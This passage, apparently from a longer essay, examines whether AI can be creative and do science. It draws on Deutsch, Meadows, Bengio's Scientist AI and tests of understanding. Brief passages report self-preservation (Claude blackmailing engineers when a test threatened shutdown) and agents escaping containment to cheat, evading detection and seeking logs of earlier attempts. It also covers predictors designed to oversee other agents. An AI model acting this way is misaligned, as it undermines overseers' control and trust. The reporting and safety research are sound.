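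### Combining, exploring and transforming

The philosopher Margaret Boden divided creativity into three kinds, and *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) adopts her division. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within accepted rules, as when a chess player discovers a new opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so people can have ideas that would have made no sense before.

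Machines have already produced results of the first two kinds. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture combined Erdős's grid with number theory that nobody had applied to it in that way, and FunSearch found its larger cap set within rules that people had set. To produce a transformational result, a machine would have to introduce a new kind of object that changes how people see a whole field.

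The history of equations shows how a problem can require a new idea. By 1824 Niels Henrik Abel had proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves every equation of the fifth degree. Yet some of these equations can be solved that way. The fifth root of 2 solves x⁵ = 2, for example, but no solution of x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 can be written using only arithmetic and roots. More examples would not have explained the difference. Évariste Galois explained it by associating each equation with a group, the set of ways of rearranging its solutions that preserve the algebraic relations among them. The structure of this group determines whether the equation can be solved with arithmetic and roots.

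Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, argues that the best-known AI results in mathematics are of a different type from Alan Turing's work. The statement of a problem like the cap set problem already specifies what kind of object to look for. But Turing had to notice that a clerk following a rule book could itself be a mathematical object, and until he did, there were no candidates to search. Gangloff considers whether a machine could propose definitions and score each one by how many interesting theorems follow from it. Gangloff thinks this would help, but that something would still have to choose what to define.

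A search among sets of points will never return a group, but a language model generates text, and a text can define a group, a Turing machine or any other concept that mathematicians have written down. It is therefore logically possible for a model to define a new concept. The remaining questions are how often a model writes a fruitful definition and whether anything recognises the definition as fruitful. Gangloff concedes that whether current models only recombine what they have learned is an open empirical question.

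Gangloff is more hopeful about concepts that mathematicians borrow from the sciences. In the 1950s they lacked a way to tell whether two endless random processes, such as tossing a fair coin and rolling a fair three-sided die, were the same process under different labels. Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai adapted the physicists' concept of entropy, which for outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is

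H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The coin has an entropy of 1 bit and the die has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so they are different processes. In 1970 Donald Ornstein proved that two such processes with equal entropy are the same. A machine that introduced a quantity like this, one that mathematicians still used decades later, would meet a demanding standard for creativity, but confirming that would take decades.

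Tom Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a related argument from physics in *LLMs can't jump*. He uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's three types of reasoning. Deduction is concluding that the grass is wet because it rained and rain wets grass. Induction is learning from many wet mornings that rain wets grass. Abduction is seeing wet grass and guessing that it rained. Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction. Einstein had little data that called for general relativity. He reached its starting point, that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, by imagining what someone would feel. Zahavy concludes that models could have derived the theory's consequences but are "structurally incapable" of the jump to its premises, and suggests that they need realistic simulations of the physical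 world to reason with.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. One episode in the history of physics can show that some discoveries require more than compressing data, but it doesn't establish what a trained network can do. The models that worked out the laws of invented worlds in the *DiscoverPhysics* tests were already doing small-scale abduction, although their trouble with hidden causes gives Zahavy's view some support.

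### Variation and selection

Perhaps creativity needs no special ability. Natural selection produced wings and eyes without any understanding of flight or optics, by making random variations and keeping those that worked. If creativity is variation plus selection, anything this process produces counts as creative as long as it is new and valuable. Those are also the criteria in psychology's standard definition of creativity, according to Budd and Scarfe. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices easily meets both.

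Interviewed by Naval (2024) in *The Deutsch Files III*, Deutsch said that the only false word in "creativity is just mixing things together" is "just". People are made of atoms, but nobody can explain the skyscrapers of Manhattan without mentioning that people had ideas. Similarly, a flying reptile's wing came about in small steps, but it was still new, since it was not already present in ancestors that could not fly.

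He thinks that explanation, unlike evolution, can skip intermediate steps that would not work. Each small change on the way to wings had to leave an animal that could survive. An engineer can suggest that an aircraft might do better with a different tail, and colleagues can criticise the idea without building a series of aircraft that fail. Likewise, evolution will not produce a defence against asteroids, because impacts happen millions of years apart and a partial defence is useless.

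A simple calculation shows how much the gaps matter. Suppose that an improved design differs from the old one in ten places, and that each place has 20 options. If every correct change helps by itself, a blind search that fixes them one at a time needs about 20 tries for each, or 200 altogether. If the changes help only when all ten are present, it needs about

20¹⁰ ≈ 10¹³

tries. An explanation can say which changes belong together, and so make the second problem as easy as the first.

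By this standard, a machine result goes beyond evolution if it crosses a gap where small steps bring no improvement. The unit distance disproof seems to have done that, since no score could have guided a search towards it. Language models also aren't limited to small steps. They can rewrite a whole program at once or suggest the new tail in one sentence, and their intermediate drafts don't have to work. Deutsch's contrast with biological evolution is sound, but language models resemble the engineer in this respect.

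The computer scientist Kenneth Stanley worries instead that someone has to choose the goal for such loops. He argues that ambitious goals are deceptive because the steps that lead to them often look irrelevant. YouTube, for example, began as a video dating site. Stanley would therefore have machines search for whatever is new and interesting, without a fixed objective. Tim Rocktäschel and colleagues have made this idea more precise. They call a system open-ended if an observer finds its products increasingly hard to predict, but can predict them better after studying more of the earlier ones. A ticking clock fails because it is predictable, and a random number generator fails because studying its past doesn't help. A machine would have to keep producing surprising but intelligible work to meet this definition, so one famous result would not be enough.

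### Creativity as freedom from stimuli

Descartes and, much later, the linguist Noam Chomsky described another kind of creativity, which people show in ordinary conversation. Someone looking at a painting might say that it is Dutch, that it clashes with the wallpaper, or that they are hungry. The painting doesn't determine which, yet whatever they say usually makes sense to the people around them. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* defends this account and distinguishes creativity from productivity, the capacity to build endless new structures out of familiar parts. A productive system is also creative if no identifiable stimulus determines how it uses this capacity, but it still uses it in ways that suit the situation.

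Language models are highly productive, but according to this paper they are not creative, because they produce output only when they receive input. The same applies to agents that work alone for hours, since their actions still trace back to a user's request. The paper also denies that the model's disproof of Erdős's conjecture was creative, and says this would hold even if the model had known the disproof was correct. Acting at random would not meet the paper's standard either. To be creative, a machine would have to act independently of identifiable stimuli, yet intentionally and appropriately in the judgment of people who did not regard it as an extension of themselves.

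The creativity theorist Mark Runco has a similar reason for calling the work of AI pseudo-creativity. Budd and Scarfe report that he agrees the products can be new and effective, but thinks a creator must also find problems and have its own motives for solving them. They reply that nobody calls what an aeroplane does pseudo-flying, even though it flies by a very different process from an albatross.

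The contrast with people is also less clear than it looks. People constantly receive input from their senses and their bodies, so nobody has seen what a person would say without any. A prompt explains why a model answers, but it is little help in predicting what a long answer will contain. In any case, solving a given problem can't require freedom from stimuli. A mathematician who proves a famous conjecture after a supervisor suggested working on it is responding to an identifiable stimulus, and the proof is just as valuable. If creativity means freedom from stimuli, machines already solve scientific problems without it.

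### Patel's question

In 2023 Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that had memorised a large part of human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel said that a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much medicine would notice that facts from different places pointed to a treatment. Part of the answer may be that a model that works only when prompted has no idle moments in which to go over what it has memorised.

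People have made discoveries this way. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to thick blood, while another group reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. The two groups rarely cited each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a later trial gave the idea some support.

But a system can know two facts without ever considering them together. A million facts make about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and going through them at one pair a second would take almost 16,000 years. The chatbots of 2023 answered immediately, usually about one topic at a time, so nobody had them look at more than a tiny fraction of the pairs. They also had little ability to tell a promising connection from a coincidence. On this explanation, they lacked search time and good judgment, both of which developers could improve.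 Deutsch's explanation is that they lacked creativity, in which case more searching would not have helped.

The results of 2026 fit the first explanation better. The unit distance disproof was a discovery made by a model, and it connected existing ideas, as Swanson's hypothesis did. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it had advanced so fast in mathematics. His forecast may prove wrong, especially for fields in which checking is slow.

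### Models that have read only old text

When a current model makes a discovery, it may have already read the key idea somewhere. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test that would rule this out, reported in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. Developers would train a model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis said that a system that passed would be an AGI.

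Several groups have built models of this kind, but none is as capable as the proposal requires. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla told the model about observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment with a lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing plausible sentences in the style of old physics books.

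Even the success is hard to interpret. Newton had already proposed that light consists of particles, so the idea was available in old text. A reader in 2026 also knows which of the model's many remarks to pick out, whereas a physicist in 1900 would have had to find the sentence about pulses among all the wrong ones. Part of the discovery therefore belongs to whoever recognised the right sentence. The lift is an even bigger hint, because thinking of it was much of Einstein's achievement.

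A larger model is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They tested whether it could learn to program, although its training text came from before digital computers. The model saw a few examples in the programming language Python and then had 100 tries at each new problem. It solved only very simple ones. In the best example, it saw a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think that this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but 100 tries are generous. A model that is right 2% of the time will succeed at least once in 100 independent tries with probability

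1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Keeping later knowledge out has been difficult. Libraries misdate books, and editors add modern introductions to old ones. Levine and colleagues filtered their text with a program that looks for anachronisms, but facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the war still got into talkie. Later stages of training can also let later knowledge in, because the team used a current Claude model to judge talkie's answers. After this training, an earlier version wrote in the bulleted lists typical of modern chatbots.

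*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tries to measure leakage by testing models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and treating correct answers about events after the cut-off as evidence of it. The paper warns that a correct answer about an earlier event may also come from a later source. In physics this could ruin the test, since a modern account of an experiment from 1887 is likely to mention Einstein's interpretation of it. Telling an ordinary model to pretend that it is 1911 does not reliably remove later knowledge, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes.

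A model can also lack information about the last years before its cut-off. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a cut-off in 1840. The researchers gave it histories that scholars compiled later, and measured how improbable the model rated the account of each year. The improbability rose gradually, starting before 1840. The court chronicles in the training text stop in 1820, because officials did not compile those of the next reign until 1856. A model with a cut-off in 1911 might similarly have learned much less about the physics of 1910, which Einstein depended on, than about that of 1890.

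Scale is the bigger problem. Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a twin of the same design trained on the modern web, and the twin did better on standard tests. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 removed only about half of the gap. Poor scanning probably accounts for some of the rest. In one experiment, models trained on raw machine scans were only 30% as efficient as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The team thinks it can collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as good as the original ChatGPT of 2022. But the original ChatGPT made no discoveries of its own, even though its training text covered relativity. If an equivalent model trained only on text up to 1911 fails to find general relativity, we will learn little about whether a much stronger model could.

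A model trained only on text from before a discovery might reproduce it because the answer leaked into the training data, or fail because it was trained at too small a scale. Tests in invented worlds avoid both problems, but agents may still find information they weren't meant to use. The British research agency ARIA (2026), which has agents work out the hidden rules of simulated worlds, found that some of them looked for the logs of earlier attempts when these were accessible. Unsolved problems can also serve as tests, with today as the cut-off date, because there is no known solution to leak. But the open problems of mathematics have already been posed, so they don't test whether a machine would have thought to look for a new theory of gravity when the old one worked so well.

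### Whether any result could refute Deutsch

When Patel asked what could falsify the claim that all interesting problems are soluble, Deutsch said it was a philosophical theory that no experiment could prove wrong. His view of creativity can look equally untestable. He credits the cat's success to its genes and the trading machine's success to its inventor. When Patel asked whether adults who can't add up a bank deposit slip could create the theory of quantum computing, Deutsch answered that, except in cases of brain damage, only culture and their own choices prevent them. On this view, neither a person's failure nor an animal's or machine's success is evidence of whether they can be creative. Deutsch gave storytelling as an example of something typically creative, and language models now routinely tell stories. He could answer that they only rearrange stories by people, but that would mean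 storytelling was never a good sign of creativity.

Deutsch also holds that anyone who calls something impossible should explain why. That is a fair demand, and it applies to his own claim that no AI short of an AGI could have thought of the smartphone. He told Naval that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it, and no such theory exists. Without one, it is hard to see how he can be confident that language models are the wrong kind of program.

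A good reply on Deutsch's behalf is that he has never said machines can't be creative. He thinks brains are computers, so some program must be able to do what people do. If a language model came up with new explanations in one field after another, his theory would imply that it was an AGI, and he could accept this without changing the theory. He would only have been wrong about which programs have the ability. He also set his standard in advance. In 2022 he said that success at chess would not count and that a new idea like the smartphone would. Someone who declines to count a proof of a conjecture that people had posed is applying the same standard.

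This reply answers the charge that the theory moves the goalposts, but the all-or-nothing step is still open to challenge. If that step is right, anything that can create explanations in one field can come to create them in others, given enough memory, time and opportunity to learn. A machine that had all three and for years still created explanations in only some fields would have the limited creativity that Deutsch denied to the cat. Current models look rather like such a machine, since they settle famous conjectures but, as METR found, are poor at designing tests of AI. Deutsch could say that the proofs are not explanations. But he told Naval that people create knowledge in mathematics the same way as in physics, and Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT, whom 张 quotes, calls the unit distance disproof a real conceptual advance that introduced some small abstractions of its own. Deutsch could also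 say that the models have the ability and have not yet learned to use it everywhere, as he says of people, but then he would have to call them AGIs.

The question now extends beyond mathematics to history. Humphries (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, reports that OpenAI's newest model can research an open historical problem from start to finish and form hypotheses along the way. A hypothesis about why something happened in the past is an explanation in the ordinary sense, and history has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean to reject bad ones. One case is weak evidence, but a few dozen like it in unrelated fields would make it very hard to maintain that models can't explain anything new.

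Deutsch could still point out that nobody had asked for a smartphone, whereas mathematicians had asked about unit distances for 80 years and about the Riemann hypothesis for much longer. If that is what separates people from machines, then machines fall short at finding problems worth solving, which has more to do with an agent's goals than with its ability to explain.

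## Whether science needs an agent with its own goals

Scientists need agency to find problems worth solving and to do several other parts of their work. "Agency" can refer to at least four abilities or conditions, and research seems to depend much more on some of them than on others.

| Kind of agency | Example | Where research seems to need it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering when asked | A program predicts a protein's shape from its sequence | Calculations, predictions, single steps of an argument |
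| Carrying a given goal through many steps | AlphaProof Nexus fails to prove a theorem one way and tries another | Long proofs, simulations, getting an experiment to work |
| Choosing the problem | Einstein looks for a new theory of gravity although the old one works well | Opening new fields, deciding when to drop a line of work |
| Having something at stake | An amoeba dies if it finds no food | No step clearly needs it |

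In a physics result from early 2026, reported by Towards AI, people and machines divided the work. Physicists use scattering amplitudes to calculate how likely a particle collision is, and by the usual argument, a certain amplitude must be zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro found an exception to that argument. Physicists worked out the amplitude by hand for up to six particles and got enormous expressions. The model simplified these, spotted a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of particles. A second OpenAI model then spent 12 hours on a proof, which people checked. Both models worked within a project run with physicists, the first by answering questions and the second by pursuing a goal.

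It is harder to say what having something at stake would add. A researcher whose reputation depends on a result may check it more carefully, or may leave out a measurement that contradicts it.

### Blood pressure and active inference

Richard Meadows thinks that stakes matter more than this, because without them nothing would act. His 2025 essay on Deep Dish relies on active inference, a theory in which living things constantly predict what their senses will report and try to keep the errors small.

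There are two ways to reduce such an error. Suppose that a body predicts a blood pressure of 120 and its sensors report 150. It could change the prediction to 150, as a weather forecaster would after a surprise. The error would disappear, but the blood pressure would still be dangerously high. Instead, the body keeps its prediction and relaxes the blood vessels until the sensors report about 120. If the error is

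(sensed − predicted)²

then learning changes the predicted value, and action changes the sensed one.

Meadows thinks all existing agents probably work this way. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of an amoeba's molecules make a living amoeba, so the amoeba has to keep acting to avoid drifting into one that doesn't. An animal must likewise keep its temperature and blood sugar within limits, and if it does this badly, it stops being an agent.

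A language model has no such variables to maintain. Meadows adds that its weights don't change while people use it, that it has no stream of sensations to compare with its predictions, and that a wrong answer doesn't threaten its existence. Errors have something like consequences during training, but not afterwards. The model can play an agent on request, but he thinks this only reflects the agency of its designers and users. He considers the objection that a model might acquire goals by learning to predict a world full of people who have them, much as it acquired some understanding. He replies that a model can imitate a hungry person without having anything like hunger.

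This argument combines control and survival, which can occur separately. A thermostat compares the temperature with a target and acts to close the gap, but a cold room doesn't threaten the thermostat. Something can therefore act on the world even if its survival doesn't depend on the result. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger comes closer to Meadows's standard, because it needs a charged battery to keep running, but that doesn't bring it any closer to doing science.

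### Goals that training could produce

Several readers in Deep Dish's later collection of comments suggest that goals come before a survival instinct. One argues that reinforcing behaviour that gets things done will produce motivation. Another says that a survival instinct follows from having goals, because an agent has to exist to achieve them.

We can see why reinforcement learning might favour the pursuit of goals by comparing two ways of doing a task with 20 steps. Suppose that a model gets each step right 90% of the time. If it never looks back, it completes the task with probability

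0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

If it can tell when a step has failed and tries that step once more, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and it completes the task with probability

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

A program that rewards only correct final answers will reward the second way of working nearly seven times as often as the first. Training then strengthens the habit of noticing that something has gone wrong and trying again, even if nobody intended to make the model persistent.

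Meadows accepts that an agent with goals would usually want to survive, but he denies that language models will become agents. In one well-known test, Claude resorted to blackmail when engineers threatened to shut it down. Meadows thinks Claude was playing a part the researchers had written for it, and points out that instances of Claude end all the time without resistance.

A reader, Ali Afroz, replies that it doesn't matter whether a system has goals of its own if it behaves as if it did. That seems right about the immediate effects, since a proof is just as good if the system that found it only acted as if it wanted one. The difference matters when we predict what a system will do in a new situation, because a system that is only acting might drop the goal, as an actor playing a doctor stops treating patients when the scene ends. But the more settings in which a system pursues the same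 goal, including some its makers didn't anticipate, the less reason there is to say that it is only acting.

Incidents in 2026 make it harder to assume that AI agents' goals simply reflect those of their users. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published that September by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection. Cheating on a task still serves a goal that someone else set, but Bengio also writes that agents coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. The agents may have adopted these goals as steps towards an assigned one, or in imitation of people in the training text.

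### Agents that work for hours or days

When Meadows wrote in 2025, AI agents could match people on hour-long tasks about half the time, and Claude could reportedly stay on a task for seven hours, but the same agents struggled to order a burrito. He also noted METR's finding that agents did worse on messier tasks, though they were improving on those too. He hoped for useful "quasi-agents" but doubted that they would lead to a general agent.

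The 4 gravitons physics blog post *AI Can’t Do Science…And Neither Can Other Humans* describes a simple way to turn a model that answers questions into one that acts. A second program repeatedly requests an instruction from the model, carries it out and reports the result back. Each call to the model is still a question and an answer, but the whole system pursues a goal.

In his reply to readers, Meadows lists three minimum requirements for an agent. The first is a persistent state in which to pursue objectives. Current agents keep files and notes, as AlphaProof Nexus does between sessions, so they can use in a later session what they learned in an earlier one. The second is a way of acting on the world to bring it closer to what the agent wants, and current agents can run programs, change files and use websites. The third is a standing reward signal in place of frozen weights. Most models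 still don't learn from rewards while they work, but error messages serve part of the same purpose. When a test fails, a coding agent changes the program and runs the test again until it passes. The failed test plays the role of the high blood pressure reading, and the agent changes the program much as the body adjusts its blood vessels.

The 2025 essay is therefore out of date in calling language models purely passive. It also said that a model cannot make the kind of prediction that leads to action, because it has no stake in the result. This is wrong, because agents that work for many hours act constantly with nothing at stake. If one spends two days on a proof and fails, it is no worse off. Meadows presented his view as "more like a strong hunch than anything else", and part of it may be right. Someone still has to start these agents and tell them, at least roughly, what to do. Having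 a stake might explain why a person starts on a problem that nobody has mentioned.

### Altman's question about quantum gravity

On 24 September 2025, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, spoke at the Berlin headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer. Telecom Live's *Would that be enough to convince you* relates that his host, Mathias Döpfner, asked about his favourite book, David Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, then brought Deutsch into the conversation live from Oxford. Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that in a few years a model called GPT-8 had solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics. The model could tell the story of how it had done so and "why it decided to work on that", though its output still looked like a language model's. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* reports that Deutsch agreed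 this would show the model was an artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The story matters to Deutsch because he thinks it is how we know people are general intelligences. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". He considers it less important to turn a motivation into actions, as a model turns a prompt into output. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarises a talk in which Deutsch called AI the opposite of AGI and said that AGIs are people. We want an ordinary program to do what we specify, but a person may reject the problem we set and work on another.

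We could not tell from a correct theory of quantum gravity what kind of system had produced it, because the same equations could come from a search through millions of candidates. But if the machine's story of how it found the theory is true, then it saw something wrong with existing physics, decided that the problem was worth years of effort and guessed at explanations.

A fluent story, however, is very weak evidence that the story is true. Language models have read a great many scientific memoirs and could write a good one about themselves. Suppose that a machine that chose its own problem tells a convincing story 99% of the time, and a machine working on an assigned problem tells one 95% of the time. If we start by thinking the two equally likely, a convincing story raises the probability that the machine chose its own problem from 0.5 to only

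0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 0.51

Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was a story of this kind. It would satisfy a teacher, but it did not describe the method Claude had used. Honesty might even count against a machine. If OpenAI had told GPT-8 to work on quantum gravity, an invented answer to Altman's question would sound better than the true one, which is that GPT-8 hadn't decided anything.

People's accounts of their own discoveries can be unreliable too. In 1890 the chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene had come to him years earlier in a dream about a snake seizing its own tail, and historians still argue about whether to believe him. But we usually have other evidence of how scientists worked, such as notebooks, letters and papers that turned out to be wrong.

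A machine could leave a much better record than Kekulé did. Its developers can keep every instruction it received and every step it wrote down, then run it again under different conditions. If its stated reason for working on quantum gravity is a puzzling new measurement, they can remove the measurement and see whether it still chooses the same problem. If removing the measurement changes the choice, that is good evidence that the stated reason is accurate. The instructions would also show how much of the choice the developers had already made.

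### Problems that scientists get from other people

If we require a machine to choose its own problems, we may be asking more of it than we ask of most scientists. The post on 4 gravitons responds to a claim on Twitter that AI can't do science even in principle because it isn't autonomous and doesn't come up with its own problems. It gives the hypothetical example of a physicist who fills a child's life with physics and talks about the field's hard problems at dinner, and whose child grows up to be a successful physicist. Most people would call the child a scientist, although the parent had a large part in choosing the problems the child works on.

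Public funding works in a similar way. Voters elect representatives, who fund agencies, which give money to scientists whose proposed problems they like. If this kind of influence disqualifies a machine, it disqualifies the scientists too. The post jokingly extends the reasoning until the reader is the only autonomous scientist and everyone else is the reader's tool.

These examples refute the claim that a machine can't do science if a person started it, but they don't show that people and machines are equally good at choosing what to study. A doctoral student given a topic may find a better question in the data and persuade the supervisor to change the project. This is possible because the original goal, perhaps to learn how a certain protein works, leaves many smaller choices open. A machine told only to "do good physics" would have to make nearly all the choices itself. If it came up with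 hypotheses its user had never thought of, it would be strange to say that it was just solving the user's problem.

The difference between pursuing a given goal and choosing a problem therefore depends partly on how much the goal leaves open. Current models can accept very open goals, but they often make poor choices within them, as METR found when models designed tests of AI. Better judgment would fix that, and it would not obviously require the model to have a stake in the outcome.

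### A design for science without goals

If people can give a machine its problems, it might be useful to science without having any goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose such a system, which they call Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their main reason is safety, since a very capable agent might resist people who interfered with its goals. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and the ability to act on the world. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would have very little ability to act because it could only give probabilities.

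It would have two parts. A world model would generate theories that explain the data and weigh them by Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

The first factor on the right favours short theories. Ten extra bits of description make a theory 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable at the start, so a complication has to pay for itself by predicting the data better. The second part, an inference machine, would answer questions by averaging over the theories. If a theory with a weight of 0.7 gives a reaction a 90% chance of working, and a rival with a weight of 0.3 gives it 20%, the answer is

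0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

There are far too many theories to go through them all, so a neural network would approximate the result.

Scientist AI is meant to estimate what is true, whereas a model that has only learned to predict text estimates what people would write. If a paper claimed that a drug works, Scientist AI would treat the paper as evidence that someone made the claim. It would then consider possible reasons for the claim, including that the drug works and that the researchers wanted it to work.

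It would propose experiments by calculating how much each would reduce the uncertainty about its theories. Suppose that a drug shrinks tumours in mice, either by poisoning the tumour cells or by attracting immune cells, and that the two explanations are equally likely. That is one bit of uncertainty. Repeating the treatment would gain nothing, because both theories predict the same result. Testing the drug on tumour cells in a dish, with no immune cells present, is more useful. Say that the cells die with probability 0.9 if the drug is a poison and 0.1 if it isn't. Whatever happens, one theory will end up with a probability of 0.9, which leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the expected gain is

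1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

Real experiments are too numerous to compare one by one. Bengio and colleagues would therefore use simulated outcomes to train a generator to suggest informative ones more often. People would carry out or simulate the experiments and add the results to the data. A safety check would reject dangerous proposals.

### How goals might return

This process requires some preferences about what is worth knowing. Counting the grains of sand on a beach would remove a great deal of uncertainty, but hardly anyone wants to know the number. People would have to decide which theories matter, so Scientist AI leaves the choice of problem to them.

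Planning is a bigger difficulty, because the best first experiment may be a dull one that makes a later experiment decisive, and finding it means working towards a result over many steps. Tool use raises the same problem, because a system that searches databases, runs simulations and reacts to what it finds usually works in a loop that looks like pursuing a goal. Critics can add that a system without such loops would lose out to competitors that had them. Bengio and colleagues admit that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. They also warn that a system designing experiments might try to tamper with its sources of information.

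Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that a research system can act even if the part that makes predictions does not. People, or ordinary program code that people can inspect, would call the tools and pass the results to the predictor, which would use them to answer the current question. The predictor's training would never reward it for what happened after someone acted on its predictions. Bengio and colleagues concede that such rewards would bring back the pressure to influence the world.

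One of the paper's examples shows what this rule is meant to prevent and what it still allows. A number goes up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects the odds. A predictor with a hidden goal of getting the number to 5 would push it up from below and down from above. The paper's formal version of the rule treats positive and negative numbers as mirror images, so a push up at 3 requires an equal push down at −3, away from 5. The predictor therefore can't steer towards 5. But if its goal were to keep the number at 0, it would push down from 3 and up from −3, which the rule allows.

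The paper also proves that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group of predictors with similar errors, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. The proof takes only a few lines of algebra, but it is harder to show that C and R are small. For that, the paper offers arguments about geometry and training but no proof for an actual system.

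This reply makes the design more plausible as a way to control agency, but it gives up the idea of research without agency. The paper mentions that creative thought may require agency, which would then belong in the surrounding code. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, describes it as a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator. The generator proposes ideas and the estimator checks them, so only the estimator has to be disinterested.

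At the end of 2026, Scientist AI is still a research project. The July paper specifies what the conversion of raw text into facts and claims must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for it. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA would donate computing resources to train and evaluate the main components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and they will initially be used to block harmful actions by other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026) gives Scientist AI a similar role, using the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch and a predictor that forecasts the consequences. Nobody has yet tested whether such a predictor can choose experiments as well as the goal-trained models it is supposed to supervise.

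## Tests of whether correct answers reflect reasoning

A single right answer is weak evidence of how a machine reached it, whether the machine chose the problem or was given it. Suppose a test asks for 17 × 23 and offers 384, 389, 391 and 397. One student may remember the answer from an old paper. Another may guess, with a one-in-four chance of being right. A third may notice that 7 × 3 = 21 and pick the only option that ends in 1. If the guess is right, all three get the same mark as a student who does the full multiplication.

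An examiner can make each of these explanations for a correct answer less likely. Asking for 37 × 43 prevents the student from reusing an answer remembered from the old paper, and offering only options that end in 1 prevents them from choosing by the last digit. If the examiner asks the same question five times, someone guessing among four options has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right every time. Repeating the question works better on language models than on students, because a model normally starts each try with no memory of the last. To check whether the student has only learned a definition, the examiner can ask what multiplication is and then what 23 chairs cost at £17 each.

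| Remedy | What it makes unlikely | What could still produce right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions | Recall of the answer | A shortcut, or a routine learned for questions of that type |
| Altered wording or details | Recall, and shortcuts that depend on what changed | Shortcuts that survive the change |
| Repeated tries | Luck | Recall or a shortcut, if it works every time |
| Asking for a definition and its use | A memorised definition | Memorised examples of its use |

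A model that solves a problem but fails when only the names are changed was relying on the wording. Another test is to change a detail that affects the answer. If the model repeats its old answer, it has misunderstood the question.

### Defining a concept and using it

Exams for people need only a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the haiku, a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question is enough to expose the mistake.

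Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a rule that sorts every possible example into right and wrong. They call a set of questions a "keystone" if, of all the interpretations that people actually have, only the correct one answers every question correctly. A person who passes must therefore have the correct interpretation. But a model might have an interpretation that no person would have, which passes the keystone and goes wrong elsewhere. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built.

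"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, were asked to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and they got 94.2% of the definitions right. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it had to say whether given examples fitted the concept, produce an example of its own, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to write lines that followed it, and then recognised that its lines didn't rhyme.

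The overall failure rates were 0.55 for judging examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them. The models misjudged about 27% of the examples, but the researchers doubled this error rate so that a score of 1 would mean chance, since random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions wrong.

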